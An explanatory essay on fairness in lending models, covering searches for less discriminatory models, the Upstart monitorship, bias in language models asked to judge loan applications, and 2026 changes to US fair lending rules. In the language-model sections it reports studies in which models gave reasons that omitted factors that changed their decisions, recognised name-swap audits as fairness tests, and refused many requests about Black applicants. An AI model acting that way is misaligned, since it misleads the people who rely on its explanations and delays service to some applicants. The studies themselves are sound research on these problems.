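Most searches compare versions of one kind of model. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, call this a "vertical" search and also recommend a "horizontal" one, which compares different kinds of model before fine-tuning them. They applied Lee and Floridi's framework to US mortgage records from 2021, comparing five kinds of model: logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, which classifies each applicant based on the five most similar past applicants. They also examined the effect of including race.

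Their case for horizontal search is mainly practical. A lender without the staff or computing power to test thousands of candidates can still compare five models and plot access to credit against the burden on Black applicants. They argue that standard fairness measures are useful but not enough for choosing a model, because a lender must also weigh how each model affects borrowers.

The proposal is sensible as a first step, and Lee and Floridi's comparison suggests the choice can matter. But the study, like theirs, has no data on defaults, so it can't show whether the fairer model would also be sound for a lender. Nearly a quarter of the 2021 records also lacked data on race.

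### Upstart and its monitor

The most detailed public account of a search on a working credit model comes from Upstart. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, claimed that lenders' use of education data penalised people who had attended colleges serving mostly minority students. Upstart disputed this. That December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

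Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for White applicants, the threshold below which the firm searches for less discriminatory models. The firm then varied the model's inputs and settings and focused on two alternatives.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Upstart's error measure, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
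| Change in accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected change in profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 4 would have brought every tested group's adverse impact ratio to at least 0.90. Model 2 would have narrowed the gap less. Upstart would have earned more in fees with either model, because more people would have taken loans.

Relman Colfax began its case for Model 2 by calculating a 68% chance that another round of validation would put the average error of Upstart's current model within 10 points of the reported figure. The firm argued that Upstart accepted this uncertainty whenever it launched a model, so it had little basis for rejecting an alternative whose expected error fell within the same range. Of Models 2 and 4, only Model 2 met that condition.

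When the firm also compared a baseline model with a fairer alternative on later loans, the alternative's disadvantage shrank from 8.9 points to 0.4. The firm had used data from that later period to choose which inputs to drop, which weakens this evidence. The firm's finding that Model 2 predicted default as well as the current model is more reassuring. Upstart's error measure also covers early repayment, which matters to investors but doesn't harm borrowers.

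Upstart replied that the two models should be compared directly on the same loans. Suppose the current model's error is 480, 500 and 520 on three sets of loans, and the alternative's is 485, 505 and 525. The ranges overlap almost completely, but the alternative's error is higher on every set. Upstart added that it depends on lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy and could take their money elsewhere.

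Upstart has the better statistical argument. The width of Relman Colfax's range depends partly on how much testing a lender does, and the firm calculated that using 15 tests instead of 5 would narrow it to about 5 points. A lender's duty to its applicants shouldn't depend on how many tests it runs. But a direct comparison can detect differences too small to matter, and a model trained to minimise one error measure will usually beat a fairer alternative on that measure. Relman Colfax warned that lenders who insist on exactly equal performance may rarely adopt an alternative.

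The firm also suggested a better way to set the tolerance, which is to base it on the loss of performance the lender accepts elsewhere. If a lender keeps using a model until its performance falls by 5%, it can't easily call a smaller fall unacceptable when the change would help Black applicants. The estimated 3.6% loss of profit still supports Upstart's position, but the estimate assumes that the current model's predictions are exactly right, and the firm found that the model overpredicted default.

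The dispute ended without a ruling. Upstart had replaced the model before the analysis was complete, so Relman Colfax never formally recommended Model 2. In its final report (2024), the firm said that Upstart had adopted nearly all its recommendations, including a search whenever a group's ratio fell below 0.90, but had not adopted the firm's tolerance for lost accuracy. Both sides asked regulators for guidance.

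Upstart developed its own search method instead, which it describes in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*. The method first trains a model purely for accuracy. A second model then adjusts the predictions, keeping them close to the originals while making it hard for a third model to detect a protected characteristic from them. Upstart reports large gains in fairness and little loss of accuracy, but Relman Colfax did not verify the method. Hiding group membership this way pushes towards demographic parity, which can conflict with calibration.

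### Whether the improvement survives

A model can look accurate and fair on past data and still be useless. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly the people in the old records who repaid, which gives it perfect accuracy on those records, and everyone in the newer records, which gives it no disparity there. They therefore propose judging an alternative model by how well it can reasonably be expected to perform on new applicants. When a court has no unused data for testing the alternative, a simple model deserves more trust than a complicated one.

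They also tested whether a model chosen for its small approval gap would keep that advantage on other records. For each method they trained 10,000 models, repeatedly drew 100 of them, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records and measured its gap on another. On a large set of income records, the chosen decision tree's gap was 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's, and the chosen random forest's was about 1 point smaller. The random forests also predicted slightly better, while logistic regression predicted worse.

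On the 1,000 German credit records, none of the reductions was statistically significant. The search picked the model that turned out fairest about 1% of the time, no better than choosing at random from 100 models. The objection is therefore serious for a lender with few records, which can find out whether it applies by retesting.

Another problem is that a critic with newer data could pick out the fairer of two models that looked identical when the lender chose between them. Laufer and colleagues would judge the lender's past conduct by the data it had at the time, though newer data can still guide its next model. They also warn against punishing lenders for rejecting a model that later proves fairer, since even an honest search will often reject such a model.

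### Whether choosing by race is using race

A defender of the input rule could say that a search brings race and gender back into the decision, because it compares models by their effects on each group. In the example that opened this section, the lender switches models because of the effect on women, and the new model rejects at least 30 men whom the old one would have approved.

Laufer and colleagues point out that the model chosen in their search does not explicitly use the protected characteristic. Two applicants with identical files get the same decision regardless of group, which separate cut-offs for each group would not guarantee. The 30 men also had no special claim to be judged by the first model, which was no more accurate and might not have been chosen under a different random seed.

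This reply is convincing when the candidates are equally accurate. If the lender gives up accuracy, the men can say that it passed over a better model because of gender. A search through enough candidates might also favour a model that uses an input mainly because it identifies women. Relman Colfax tested separately for inputs whose predictive value came largely from their correlation with a protected characteristic. A lender could run the same test on its chosen alternative, but the test can miss combinations of inputs, as the Input Accountability Test can.

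Someone who believes that race and gender must play no part at any stage will object whatever the courts decide. But under that rule, the lender could not replace the first model with the second, even though switching would cost it nothing.

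## Language models that judge loan applications

The credit models in earlier sections learned from records of past loans. A lender could instead give an application to a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask whether to approve it. Such a model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Its developer then trains it to follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour, including discrimination. Neither stage trains it specifically to predict whether a borrower will repay.

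Software puts the applicant's details into a prompt that ends with a question such as "Should this loan be approved?" The language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the lender approves the loan if "yes" is more probable than "no". That probability isn't a risk score, and the lender hasn't set a cut-off. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) sent the same mortgage applications to eight language models, whose approval rates ranged from 58% to 100%.

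A language model can also read free text, such as a letter explaining a missed payment, which might help an applicant whose poor figures have a reasonable explanation. But names, universities and writing style carry information about race and gender, as proxies do in conventional models.

Lenders do not normally let language models decide by themselves who gets credit. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers, describe language models as non-standard for this purpose and typically worse than established models at predicting from tables of figures. They see more promise in hybrids, where a language model extracts information from documents for a conventional model. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report that 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, but this figure covers every kind of AI and includes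 uses such as sorting documents. Even a language model that only summarises files could affect decisions, because a slanted summary may sway the person who reads it.

### Tests of newer models

Recent models treat applicants almost alike when only the name changes. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, put 40 names signalling race and gender on each of 12 fictional credit files. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the applications from 1 to 5, approved or refused them, and ranked them in groups of four. The study tested hiring and medical triage in the same way. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Small effects remain possible, since a penalty of about 0.13 places in the loan rankings could have gone undetected.

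When four applications differed only in the applicants' names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked later what the request was for, they identified it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applications also varied in quality, which the models identified as a fairness test only 2% of the time. In those rankings, being listed first moved an applicant up 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect the study measured.

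The credit files came from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which also describes an error that can lead auditors to find discrimination where there is none. An auditor might compare the gap between the best- and worst-treated of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same model. The range of six noisy averages is naturally wider than the difference between two, so the gap looks about 2.25 times too large even if the model treats every group the same.

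Tripathy and Buckmann created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with White names. Its decisions differed within 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. Someone concerned with approval rates would find nothing wrong here, while a strict defender of the input rule could object to all 22 differences. However, swapping one White name for another might also have changed a few decisions.

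Neighbourhoods had a much larger effect in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had rejected, all from areas with large minority populations. They gave each language model two versions of every application, the original and one altered to use the neighbourhood figures of a mostly White area in the same metropolitan region with similar relative income. The applicant's finances were the same in both. Llama 3.1 8B rejected the original version 12 percentage points more often on average. For Hispanic areas in New York, it rejected 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones.

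Tripathy and Buckmann found no gap by name in the same Llama model, so a lender can't assume that a model that passes one test will pass the other. Unlike Tripathy and Buckmann, Agarwal and colleagues did not include a credit score in their applications, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood details also gave the minority percentage of the population, which a lender has no obvious need to supply. The mortgage software that Bhutta and colleagues studied was not allowed to consider neighbourhood at all. The four models in the test were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result is a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

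### Reasons that omit what mattered

A language model can explain its loan decision in writing, but the explanation may leave out something that changed the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven models. One language model suggested features that might matter and edited each application to make a feature more or less prominent. The researchers then checked whether the decisions shifted and whether the written reasoning cited the feature. They counted an influence as unstated if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

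Five of the seven models approved women 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often than men without citing gender as a factor. Claude Sonnet 4 approved minority applicants 3.7 to 6 points more often, and QwQ-32B approved them about 2 points more often. In one pair of applications, adding a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its reasoning never mentioned religion, but it treated the same level of debt as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

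Three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured a formal tone. These unstated preferences could hurt immigrants or people with less education, and an audit that varied only applicants' names would miss them.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the reasons given for refusals could differ by the racial or ethnic makeup of an applicant's area even when refusal rates were nearly equal. Mistral 7B refused the two versions of each application at almost the same rate. But among the New York applications it refused in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of those from Hispanic areas and 7.7% of the same applications with White-area details. Lenders have to explain refusals, and "Other" gives an applicant little to act on. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for Black areas in Georgia, although the applications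 contained no credit history.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, ran an early broad test at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They wrote 70 yes-or-no questions, 11 of them about finance, including loans and mortgages. Varying the person's age, gender and race gave 9,450 versions. If p is the probability that the model gives to "yes", their discrimination score is

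ln[p / (1 − p)] for the person − ln[p / (1 − p)] for a 60-year-old White man

with all other details the same. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't White, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when the request gave a name instead of stating the person's race. Anthropic said that it neither endorsed nor permitted using the model for automated decisions of this kind.

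Bowen and colleagues found the opposite racial pattern in mortgages. They submitted 1,000 real applications in six versions each, combining two races (Black or White) with three credit scores, for 6,000 requests. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approving Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than White applicants, about the same effect as taking 120 points off a White applicant's credit score. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. The gap was wider for people with low scores. On an average mortgage, a Black borrower with a score of 654 would have paid about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

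All eight models in the wider test suggested higher rates for Black applicants. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to only 74% of the requests that described the applicant as Black, compared with nearly 100% for White applicants. Its developer may have intended these refusals as a safeguard, but at a lender they could delay Black applicants' loans.

### Evidence from real loans

In most of these experiments, the applicants or their key details were invented and no money was lent. Even where the applications were real, the altered versions have no repayment history, so the experiments can show whether a name or neighbourhood changes the model's answer, but not whether that answer was a good lending decision.

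Bowen and colleagues matched 1,000 mortgages made in 2022 to the borrowers' true credit scores and later payment records. When GPT-4 Turbo had no information on race, the interest rates it suggested were strongly correlated with the rates lenders had charged. Its rates also helped to predict who would fall behind on payments, even after the researchers accounted for the lenders' pricing. Once they controlled for credit risk, neither the lenders' rates nor the model's differed by race. When they gave the model each borrower's actual race, it suggested substantially higher rates for Black borrowers, although Black and White borrowers had similar delinquency rates.

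A lender using GPT-4 Turbo with race included couldn't defend the surcharge as more accurate pricing, whereas in the audit by Coots and colleagues, adding race corrected a real error in the risk estimates. However, a sample of 1,000 could miss a modest difference in delinquency. All of these borrowers had also already been approved, so the test can't show how the model would handle people whom lenders refuse.

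Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, tested ten open models on loan datasets from Ghana, Germany and the United States. When the applications were in a standard data format and the request included no worked examples, none of the models predicted as well as a simple logistic regression trained on the same data. Most did no better than a rule that approved everyone or refused everyone. Including a few worked examples in the request helped. These models were old by 2026 standards, but any lender could repeat the comparison with logistic regression using a newer model.

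None of these studies observed a lender using a language model to make live credit decisions.

### What the remedies achieved

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. When Bowen and colleagues added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" to their requests, the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Telling the model to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. Tamkin and colleagues eliminated most of the differences in Claude 2's answers by adding text such as a statement that discrimination is illegal.

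Agarwal and colleagues had much less success. They told the model in one instruction to ignore neighbourhood demographics, and in another to act as a fair lending examiner. The table shows the average extra refusals for minority areas, in percentage points.

| Model | No instruction | Ignore demographics | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Finance version of Llama | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
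| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A third instruction, to be fair and follow credit discrimination law, raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. It also made the four models more likely to give "Other" as a reason for refusing minority-area applications. The number of comparisons with a significant disparity in that reason rose from 20 of 60 to 35. The researchers used one generic chat format for every model, which may have weakened the instructions. Even so, a lender should test how an instruction affects its own model before relying on it.

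Removing names and racial labels is more dependable, but it has limits. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the label with a typically Black or White name, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates. When they removed the name too, the model still suggested rates 0.06 points higher for applications that listed a city with many Black residents than for those that listed a city with few.

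An applicant's university can also reveal race. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) gave five open models 197 simulated mortgage applications, naming either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, where less than 1% of students identify as Black. The models suggested interest rates that averaged 0.01 to 0.16 percentage points higher for Howard. The two universities also differ in religion and location, so race may not explain all of the gap. A lender can easily delete a university from a form, but finding every such clue in a letter is harder.

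Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. The fine-tuned models in these studies were adapted for financial knowledge, which does not guarantee fairness. The finance version of Llama had a smaller approval gap than the original, but was more likely to cite insufficient cash when refusing applications from minority areas. Azime and colleagues warn that financial fine-tuning may amplify gender bias, because among German applicants who would repay, one such model had a 16-point gap between the approval rates for women and men. That evidence is weak, since random guessing produced a 38-point gap in the same test, which covered only about 200 people.

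Cook and Kazinnik tried changing the model's internal activity instead. They compared the activity produced by sentences identical except for the words "Black" and "white", and extracted a pattern representing the difference. They added or subtracted some of that pattern while the model processed an application. This reduced racial gaps in suggested interest rates by about a third on average and by roughly 70% at best. In Mistral 7B, for example, the average difference fell from 0.14 to 0.04 points when the full application stated the applicant's race.

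The method has two drawbacks for a lender. Cook and Kazinnik chose the adjustment strength that worked best on their simulated applications, so it may work less well on new ones. They also applied the adjustment to only one racial group's applications at a time. To stop the model from responding to race this way, a lender would have to know or guess each applicant's race and run a different version of the model for some groups, which breaks the input rule.

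Tripathy and Buckmann used a similar technique to test whether racial information could still affect Gemma's even-handed decisions. They took 32 approved applications with White names and added up to 40 times the average difference between the model's internal representations of Black and White names. At the highest setting, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Shifting refused applications with Black names in the opposite direction rarely produced approvals. The model therefore still contained racial information that could affect a decision, although an ordinary name produces a far smaller shift. They also found that instructions that never mentioned race, or a small amount of further training, could bring back a racial gap. A lender that changes the instructions or trains the model further should test it again.

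### When the model favours the disadvantaged group

Claude 2 favoured people who weren't White, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured minority applicants without its output stating this. Both failed the input rule, because people with the same finances got different answers based on race, and the rule applies whichever group benefits. Tamkin and colleagues seem to have accepted this standard, since they aimed to reduce discrimination in favour of a group as well as against it.

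An outcome rule might count the same behaviour as progress. If a lender would otherwise approve 70% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants, a 6-point advantage for Black applicants would cut the gap from 20 points to 14. The effect on equal opportunity would depend on how many of the extra borrowers repaid, and a model that wasn't trained on repayment records may choose them badly.

The advantage is also an unintended result of training. The lender did not choose its size, the model's explanation may not mention it, and a different model may reverse it, as GPT-4 Turbo did. Under the theories of demeaning and subordination, a lender could favour a long-excluded group, but it could instead do so by setting a different cut-off for that group and measuring the results.

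Passing a name test is no evidence that a model satisfies an outcome rule, because the test holds income, debt and credit history constant, and differences in these produce most of the gap in approvals.

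## What the law allows in the United States and Europe

Most of the moral theories discussed earlier would allow a lender to use gender to correct an overestimate of women's risk, and several would prohibit it from using race to correct an underestimate of Black borrowers' risk. American and European law prohibit both corrections, however accurate the model. The two legal systems differ on neutral policies that put one group at a disadvantage. A European lender must be able to justify such a policy. American lenders also had to for nearly 50 years, but in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal credit rules, decided that the main statute on credit discrimination had never required this justification.

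### The two American statutes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers nearly all lending, from credit cards to small business loans. Congress passed it in 1974 to ban discrimination by sex and marital status, and two years later added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Some lenders had discriminated openly. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the text of the April rule, mentions one that gave applicants points for their race and national origin. The Act applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction", so it governs loan prices as well as refusals.

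The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other housing transactions, and also protects disabled people and families with children. A mortgage lender has to obey both this act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Apart from state law, a company that makes only personal loans, like the online platform that Coots and colleagues audited, is subject only to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

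Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows a statistically sound credit score to include age, provided the lender doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against her. The score may not include any other protected characteristic, even one that improves the forecast. A real lender therefore couldn't use the aware model from the audit, or use gender only to lower women's prices and leave everyone else's alone.

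Lenders have more freedom to use race and sex to check their own decisions than to make them. The ban on asking for an applicant's race outside mortgages has an exception for lenders testing their own compliance, but they must keep the information out of the credit decision.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

From 1977 Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without using a protected characteristic or intending to discriminate. The test came from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that demanded diplomas and test scores. These requirements kept out far more Black than White workers, and the employer couldn't show that they were related to the job.

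A claim of this kind has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular policy has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the need about as well.

The lender described earlier used a model that relied on unbroken employment and left an 18-point gap between women and men. To challenge the model in court, a woman the lender refused would first have to show that the weight on employment caused the gap. The lender would reply that employment history predicts default. She could then present the second model, which was just as accurate and had a much smaller gap, and the lender would probably lose. If no such model existed, the lender could lawfully keep using the first.

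The effects test is therefore a much weaker outcome rule than demographic parity or any other statistical measure of fairness, because it prohibits only the part of a gap that the lender doesn't need. This is also why lenders began to search for less discriminatory models. In such a search, the lender carries out the third step in advance, using data that only it has. The woman in the example has neither the lender's model nor its loan records, and would struggle to get past the first step without a lawsuit or a regulator's help.

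### What changed on July 21, 2026

The CFPB proposed its new version of Regulation B in November 2025. It received about 64,500 comments, most of which opposed the proposal, and adopted it unchanged. The new version took effect on July 21, 2026.

Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion violates the regulation only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics".

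Whether a lender may use a variable in a credit model depends on that intention. Suppose training gives weight to occupation partly because most office workers are women, as in an earlier example. Nobody chose occupation for that reason, so the lender may keep it. A lender that added neighbourhood to keep out Black applicants would still break the law.

A harder case is a lender that learns from its own tests that an input predicts default mostly by acting as a proxy for race, but keeps the input because it is profitable. The old rules would have required the lender to justify keeping it. Under the new rules, the lender can argue that knowing about an effect is different from intending it, though a court might treat that knowledge as evidence of intent. One commenter asked the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone don't prove intentional discrimination, but the agency declined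 and left the question of evidence to the courts.

Because the new text also covers "advantaging," it would forbid the method that Kelley and colleagues tested. A lender that inferred applicants' gender to help underrated women would be using a proxy with the intention of advantaging them.

Searching for a less discriminatory model is easier to defend, because the model the lender picks need not use any input as a stand-in for gender. Some lenders' groups that supported the rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep inferring applicants' race to check for compliance, and keep examining how their policies affect different groups. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to explain other laws. The rule doesn't forbid such tests, but a lender outside the mortgage market now has less legal reason to search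 for a fairer model, and may worry that the search itself will look like favouritism.

A separate change narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only words and images that the lender knows, or should know, would lead a reasonable person to expect refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic, so it doesn't cover the choice of where to open branches. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, argues that the old version had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they placed branches and advertising. The change matters for models too, because people who never apply don't appear in the approval rates.

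### The dispute about what Congress meant

The CFPB bases its case on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Texas housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions, not just to people's state of mind, and if that reading fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The main employment statute has similar language about practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase and bans discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" race or sex, which the CFPB reads as a ban on intentional discrimination.

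Its critics read the same words differently. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organisation, points out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* when it described barriers that employers had to remove whatever their intentions. The CFPB replies that the Court used "because of" and "on the basis of" in *Griggs* without apparent distinction, so Congress could hardly have meant to signal anything by choosing one of them. That seems right, and the phrase alone doesn't prove much for either side.

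Another part of the Act lets courts setting punitive damages consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. Critics take this to imply that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks it could refer to degrees of intention, such as acting on purpose versus acting recklessly. That reading is possible but not the most natural.

The CFPB's argument is weakest on the Fair Housing Act's provision on home loans, which doesn't mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court held that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB explains this by pointing to a neighbouring exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which it says would be pointless unless using neutral factors could break the law. It finds nothing comparable in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whose exemptions all protect conduct that would otherwise be intentional discrimination. But the CFPB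 concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it first passed the home loan provision.

The critics' best evidence is a 1976 Senate committee report, which said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB objects that Congress votes on statutes, not committee reports. Some of its supporters add that the statute's key words date from 1974, before the report was written. However, Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976, so its members voted on those words again with the report available to them.

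NFHA adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination, and that eight federal bodies jointly accepted disparate impact claims in 1994. The rejected bills are fairly weak evidence, because a bill can fail for many reasons. The courts of appeals have said surprisingly little on the question. Two have held that the Act covers disparate impact, but neither analysed its wording, and a higher court later vacated one of the decisions on other grounds. Two others assumed for the sake of argument that the Act covers it.

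A court that follows *Inclusive Communities* closely could reasonably accept the CFPB's reading of the text, but one that gives weight to what Congress intended would probably agree with the critics.

### Intention and automated models

The CFPB also fears that lenders worried about disparate impact will balance approvals by race, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and will avoid new methods whose effects they can't foresee. It adds that disparate-impact liability could burden developers of AI models that might widen access to credit. Opponents answer that the CFPB gave no examples of racial balancing, and that loans differ from university places because approving one applicant doesn't require refusing another.

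The comparison with universities is only partly right. A lender with enough money can approve everyone who qualifies, but changing the model still moves people across the cut-off, as it did some of the men in the career-break example. However, the effects test never required a lender to adopt an alternative that did not meet its needs.

The critics' main practical argument is that intention is a poor test for software. A loan officer who dislikes Black applicants may leave evidence of it in emails, but a model has no intentions, and its developers may have done nothing except minimise a penalty. NFHA warns that automated models can "bake in" earlier discrimination without anyone choosing that result. The CFPB doesn't really dispute this, but says that if the Act doesn't cover neutral policies with unequal effects, Congress made that choice.

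As a result, American lending law outside housing restricts little more than the inputs to a decision. A lender must not use race or sex, or deliberately use a proxy for either. Federal credit rules do not cover a gap that arises by accident, even if the lender could remove it at no cost.

### Special purpose credit programs

A special purpose credit program offers loans to a group that would otherwise have trouble getting them. In 1976, Congress exempted these programs from the ban on discrimination. The looser cut-off for Black applicants described earlier would be one example. Under the old Regulation B, a for-profit bank could adopt such a cut-off if it had a written plan and if members of the group would probably be refused, or offered worse terms, under the bank's usual standards.

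Since July 21, a for-profit lender may not use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The CFPB reasons that Congress meant the exemption for people who "would effectively be denied credit" without it. After 50 years of laws against credit discrimination, it finds no evidence of any market where people can't get credit because of their race or sex, even if some lenders still discriminate.

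That is a very demanding standard. Hardly anyone claims that Black Americans can't get credit anywhere, and supporters of these programs worry more about higher prices and more frequent refusals. The immediate cause is often a low credit score, which may itself result from lower family wealth or older discrimination. The CFPB says that a lender should then build its program around the immediate cause. It could lend to people with little credit history, for instance, or to everyone in low-income areas, as long as this isn't a pretext for selecting by race. A program for applicants with little credit history but good rent records, like Ruth in the earlier example, would be lawful and might help many of the same people, but it would miss those whose disadvantage doesn't show up in any permitted category.

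For-profit programs may still select by religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise go without the loan because of that characteristic. Commenters objected that a lender would in effect have to swear that it would break the law without the program. The CFPB replied that anyone seeking an exception to a ban on discrimination should have to explain why it is necessary. Few lenders are likely to sign such a statement. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, written for consumer lawyers, concludes that the rule practically ends for-profit programs.

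The new limits don't apply to programs that a law expressly authorises, or to non-profit organisations that lend to their members or to an economically disadvantaged group. But the CFPB also called its 2020 advice on how to set up a program outdated and withdrew it, as Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports.

### The two lawsuits

NFHA filed the first challenge on May 27, 2026, in the federal court for the District of Columbia. It sued together with Rise Economy, a California non-profit, and BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that test credit models for discrimination. According to the NFHA complaint, the two companies have lost work because lenders are cutting back on fair lending tests in response to the rule. The companies have an interest in saying so, but one would expect lenders to test less when a legal duty disappears.

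The plaintiffs also challenge how the CFPB made the rule. The agency allowed 32 days for comments, a period that included Thanksgiving, and didn't convene a panel of small businesses. The plaintiffs argue that Russell Vought, its acting director, had no lawful authority to issue rules. A court could strike down the rule on one of these grounds without deciding whether the Act covers disparate impact.

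Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, notes that the plaintiffs didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, which might have kept the old rules in place during the case. Judge Beryl Howell set a slow timetable. The plaintiffs' main argument was due on September 29 and the government's on November 10. The plaintiffs' reply is due on December 22 and the government's last brief on January 12, 2027, so a decision is unlikely before then. The blog predicts an appeal, possibly to the Supreme Court, where it says the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

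The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second case in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. Rouzer explains that they challenge the same three changes. The two courts could reach conflicting decisions.

Lenders may rely on the new text for now. Courts have the final say on what a statute means, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), calls it unclear whether they will accept the CFPB's reading. But the Act protects a lender that follows an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes that regulation down. A borrower who sues over a refusal in late 2026 could therefore lose even if the court agrees with her about what Congress intended.

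### What mortgage lenders and the states still require

The CFPB's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under that law. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to withdraw its disparate impact regulations. Withdrawing them would leave lenders and courts with less guidance, but it couldn't end the claims, because the Supreme Court has held that the Act itself allows them.

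In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. Where no federal examiner checks for it, enforcement depends on private lawsuits and the states.

*NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance on September 17, 2026, promising to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, partly over a credit model that used the average default rate at an applicant's college. New York's financial regulator examined Apple Card's decisions for both the use of gender and unequal effects. Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but postponed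 it before it took effect.

New Jersey has gone furthest, with disparate impact rules that took effect in late 2025. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to block them. The association's lawyers call the rules "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). Their central argument, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, is that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices, which they say federal law forbids.

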